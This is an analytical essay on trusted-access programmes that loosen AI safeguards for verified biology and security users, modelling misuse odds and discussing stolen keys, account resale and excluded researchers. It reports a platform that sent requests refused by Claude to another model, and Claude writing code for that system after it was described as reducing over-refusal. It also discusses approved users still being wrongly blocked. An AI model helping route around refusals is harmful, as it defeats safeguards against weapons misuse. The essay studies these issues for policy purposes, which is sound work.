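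OpenAI has a further programme for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. The programme, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers vaccine development, public health, laboratory support and supervised teaching, among other uses. Members must report any suspected misuse of their access within 24 hours. OpenAI explains the need for looser safeguards in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, where it concedes that its standard ones "can create high friction for some researchers".

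### How much a credential changes the odds

Suppose that a million legitimate users and 100 malicious ones want help with the same dual-use task, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 10,000. A developer introduces a credential, which 60% of the legitimate users obtain but only 3% of the malicious ones. (All these numbers are invented.) The holders are then 600,000 legitimate users and three malicious ones, and the odds of misuse among them are 1 to 200,000. In general:

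odds among holders = odds before × (share of malicious users who hold the credential ÷ share of legitimate users who hold it)

In the example, this is 1/10,000 × 0.03/0.60, or 1/200,000.

If a miss is 100,000 times as harmful as a wrong block, then under Elkan's rule the developer should block a request when the odds that it is harmful exceed 1 to 100,000. The developer should therefore block the request from a user it has not checked and allow the same request from a user with verified access. An unverified claim to be an authorised tester would not justify allowing it, because anyone can make that claim.

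The wording of a request still matters after verification. Suppose a malicious user is 10,000 times as likely as a legitimate one to ask for working ransomware. If the credential and the wording are independent evidence, the odds of misuse for that request are 1 to 20 even when a credential holder sends it. A developer would therefore loosen a classifier for verified users instead of switching it off.

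The credential also raises the odds of misuse among users without one to about 1 to 4,100, because that group contains 400,000 legitimate users and 97 malicious ones. But lacking a credential is evidence of misuse only if the person could have obtained one. For students who are not allowed to apply, the odds stay at 1 to 10,000. A developer that tightened its safeguards for everyone without a credential would be penalising those students for its own eligibility rules.

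### Stolen and misused credentials

The benefit depends heavily on keeping the credential from malicious users. If 6% of them held it instead of 3%, the odds among holders would be 1 to 100,000, exactly at the limit.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who broke into companies, stole API keys for AI models, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key stolen from a verified company could also have given them looser safeguards. Replacing keys every seven days would limit how long a stolen key is useful, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access.

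An attacker may also qualify with a genuine record. One of the criminals in the same report claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted. People who earn bug bounties are among those eligible for Defense Access, so this record could have supported an application.

Account sharing causes a different problem because the example counts users rather than the requests a classifier evaluates. If each malicious account holder sent 20 times as many requests as a legitimate one, the odds of misuse per request would return to 1 to 10,000. Anthropic found one account that resold access to more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

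Companies therefore keep monitoring users after approval. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. But the requirement to store conversations can deter legitimate members. A hospital may have to keep patient records confidential, and a security team may not want another company to hold a list of its unpatched flaws.

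Anthropic plans to store the data in customer-controlled cloud systems and run automated monitoring there. It promised to introduce this in phases from the autumn of 2026, and still lists the option as unavailable on its page for Mythos 5.2, a model released in November. In the meantime, some organisations that already have an exemption can join the security programme without data retention.

### More capable help

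Verified users get more capable help, so a malicious one can do more harm. The table shows how this and an increase in theft would affect the example.

| | Malicious users with the credential | Odds of misuse among holders | Limit for blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3% | 1 to 200,000 | 1 to 100,000 | Allow |
| More theft and forgery | 15% | 1 to 40,000 | 1 to 100,000 | Block |
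| Each miss does ten times the harm | 3% | 1 to 200,000 | 1 to 1 million | Block |
| Misses and wrong blocks both do ten times the harm | 3% | 1 to 200,000 | 1 to 100,000 | Allow |

The last row matters because a wrong block probably harms an expert more than it harms an average user. If better help increases the value of legitimate work and the harm from misuse to the same degree, the decision does not change.

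Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much more capable the help is. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% at rediscovering known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The scores for designing proteins that bind to a target were 85.1% and 82.6%. The gap is wider in practice because unverified users get Opus 5.5 with safeguards on. But test scores can't be converted into an amount of harm, so a developer has to estimate how much worse it would be to miss misuse by a verified user.

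### Approvals, waiting times and remaining blocks

A developer would most need to know the example's 60% and 3% figures, but the companies' guides to these programmes do not even give the number of people or organisations approved. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences access programme, without saying how many. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but these did not come with looser safeguards.

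Project Glasswing, which is separate from the Cyber Verification Program, gave selected organisations an earlier Mythos model for defensive security work. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that it began with about 50 members. According to Anthropic, partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with the model. This suggests that restricted access can be very useful to defenders, but it does not show how many applicants the Cyber Verification Program accepts or rejects.

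Anthropic gives target waiting times rather than measured ones. In October it said reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets it in the meantime. Members who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos. A firm that wants to use its access on clients' systems needs another approval, which takes about a week. A tester whose contract starts within a week would probably have to begin without approval. OpenAI's guides to Daybreak and GPT-Rosalind give no target times.

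Both companies acknowledge that approved users are still sometimes blocked, but neither says how often. Anthropic warns members to expect refusals and classifier blocks on permitted security work while it refines its safeguards, and OpenAI says its checks may occasionally flag legitimate research.

A block rate would be hard to interpret without the reason for each block. Some blocks have administrative causes. A member who signs in to a personal account gets the ordinary safeguards, and a company that exceeds its 75 places for Red Team Access loses that access for all its teams until it is back within the limit. Other blocks are correct under the programme's rules, such as when someone with Defense Access tries to build an offensive tool. Only the rest are classifier errors. Anthropic could publish the number of errors reported through its false positive form, although many users will not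 bother to fill it in.

### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. The company did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries to protect them.

In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to find genetic changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but this project was planned for a military research institute. The requests came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. Claude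 wrote much of the code for a later version of this system because the developers described it as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models, this researcher could use only two of its weakest, and Anthropic judged that these two models had given limited, mostly clerical help.

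In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to strengthen one.

The last two scientists worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes such as developing new painkillers. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier mostly let this work through by design, because its purpose was to keep novices from obtaining known weapons.

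Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes beyond this evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", and the company says it erred on the side of caution. Some of the five may therefore be false positives, meaning that Anthropic banned people who were doing legitimate research. It banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, which breached its terms whatever their purpose.

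These cases are a problem for verified access because the people in them were real scientists, several with institutional or state support, and a check of their qualifications would have counted in their favour. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist could answer every question on an application honestly. If a state programme's scientists can get the credential as easily as anyone else, the 3% in the example becomes 60% for them, and the credential does not lower the odds.

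Anthropic argues instead that a classifier cannot reliably identify a scientist's intent from technical text, so it can safely offer its most advanced help in biology only through programmes for trusted users. The cases partly support this. All five involved people who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and they would have had to say who and where they were in an application. A check on the employer could also have revealed the military institute in the chikungunya case. Stored conversations helped too, since Anthropic learned about the state support for the venom research from information the scientist had shared with Claude.

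Credentials are probably more useful against amateurs than against state scientists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the main threat as AI making it easier for less skilled people and states to develop biological weapons. An amateur would struggle to show that they have a laboratory and an employer, so the 3% is more plausible for amateurs than for state scientists.

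Screening users by institution also excludes harmless research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and banning the institutions would stop them along with the few that caused concern.

### Who is left out

Students can rarely get access on their own. The scientist who leads a lab at an American university can apply for GPT-Rosalind on the lab's behalf, and a university can ask OpenAI to cover supervised teaching with its general models. A student who has not yet joined an approved lab has neither option, and OpenAI warns that one lab's approval does not cover another lab just because its members have a university email address.

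Independent biologists have even fewer options. OpenAI's guide to GPT-Rosalind describes no way for individuals to get access, and OpenAI's biology programme for general models accepts only organisations. OpenAI also asks applicants to that programme to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, which a two-person company may lack.

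A self-employed penetration tester can join Anthropic's programme as an individual, but only for Defense Access, which does not include penetration testing or work for clients. The tester could form a company and apply for Red Team Access. A small firm without an industry listing or accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates. A one-person company would therefore have to qualify another way, such as with a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It would then have to apply again for permission to work for clients.

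Access also depends on location. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations around the world have been able to apply since September, but the plan for academic labs covers only American universities. A lab in Brazil would need its institution to have a commercial agreement with OpenAI. Scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve cannot apply to it.

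The companies have partly answered these complaints by creating lower tiers. Discovery offers a model for everyday biology to organisations that do not qualify for Research, and Defense Access admits bug bounty hunters, volunteer open-source maintainers, and other individuals. OpenAI has also admitted at least one person outside a large institution to its security programme, Liu, who mentions the enrolment in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post about applying to Anthropic.

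A photo ID is weak evidence of good intent, because most malicious people have one too. It is more useful for enforcement, because a company that knows who somebody is can keep that person out after a ban, which did not happen with the operator of the chikungunya platform. For stronger evidence of intent, a developer could let professional bodies vouch for freelancers, as lab leaders already do for their students. Anthropic already accepts security certificates as part of an organisation's application, and it could do the same for individuals.

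Biology does not yet have a similar route, so rules written with verified users in mind put independent researchers at a disadvantage. BioTIER, for example, gives a product credit for refusing questions that only verified researchers should have answered. A virologist without an eligible employer may have a good reason to ask one of those questions but no verification programme to join.
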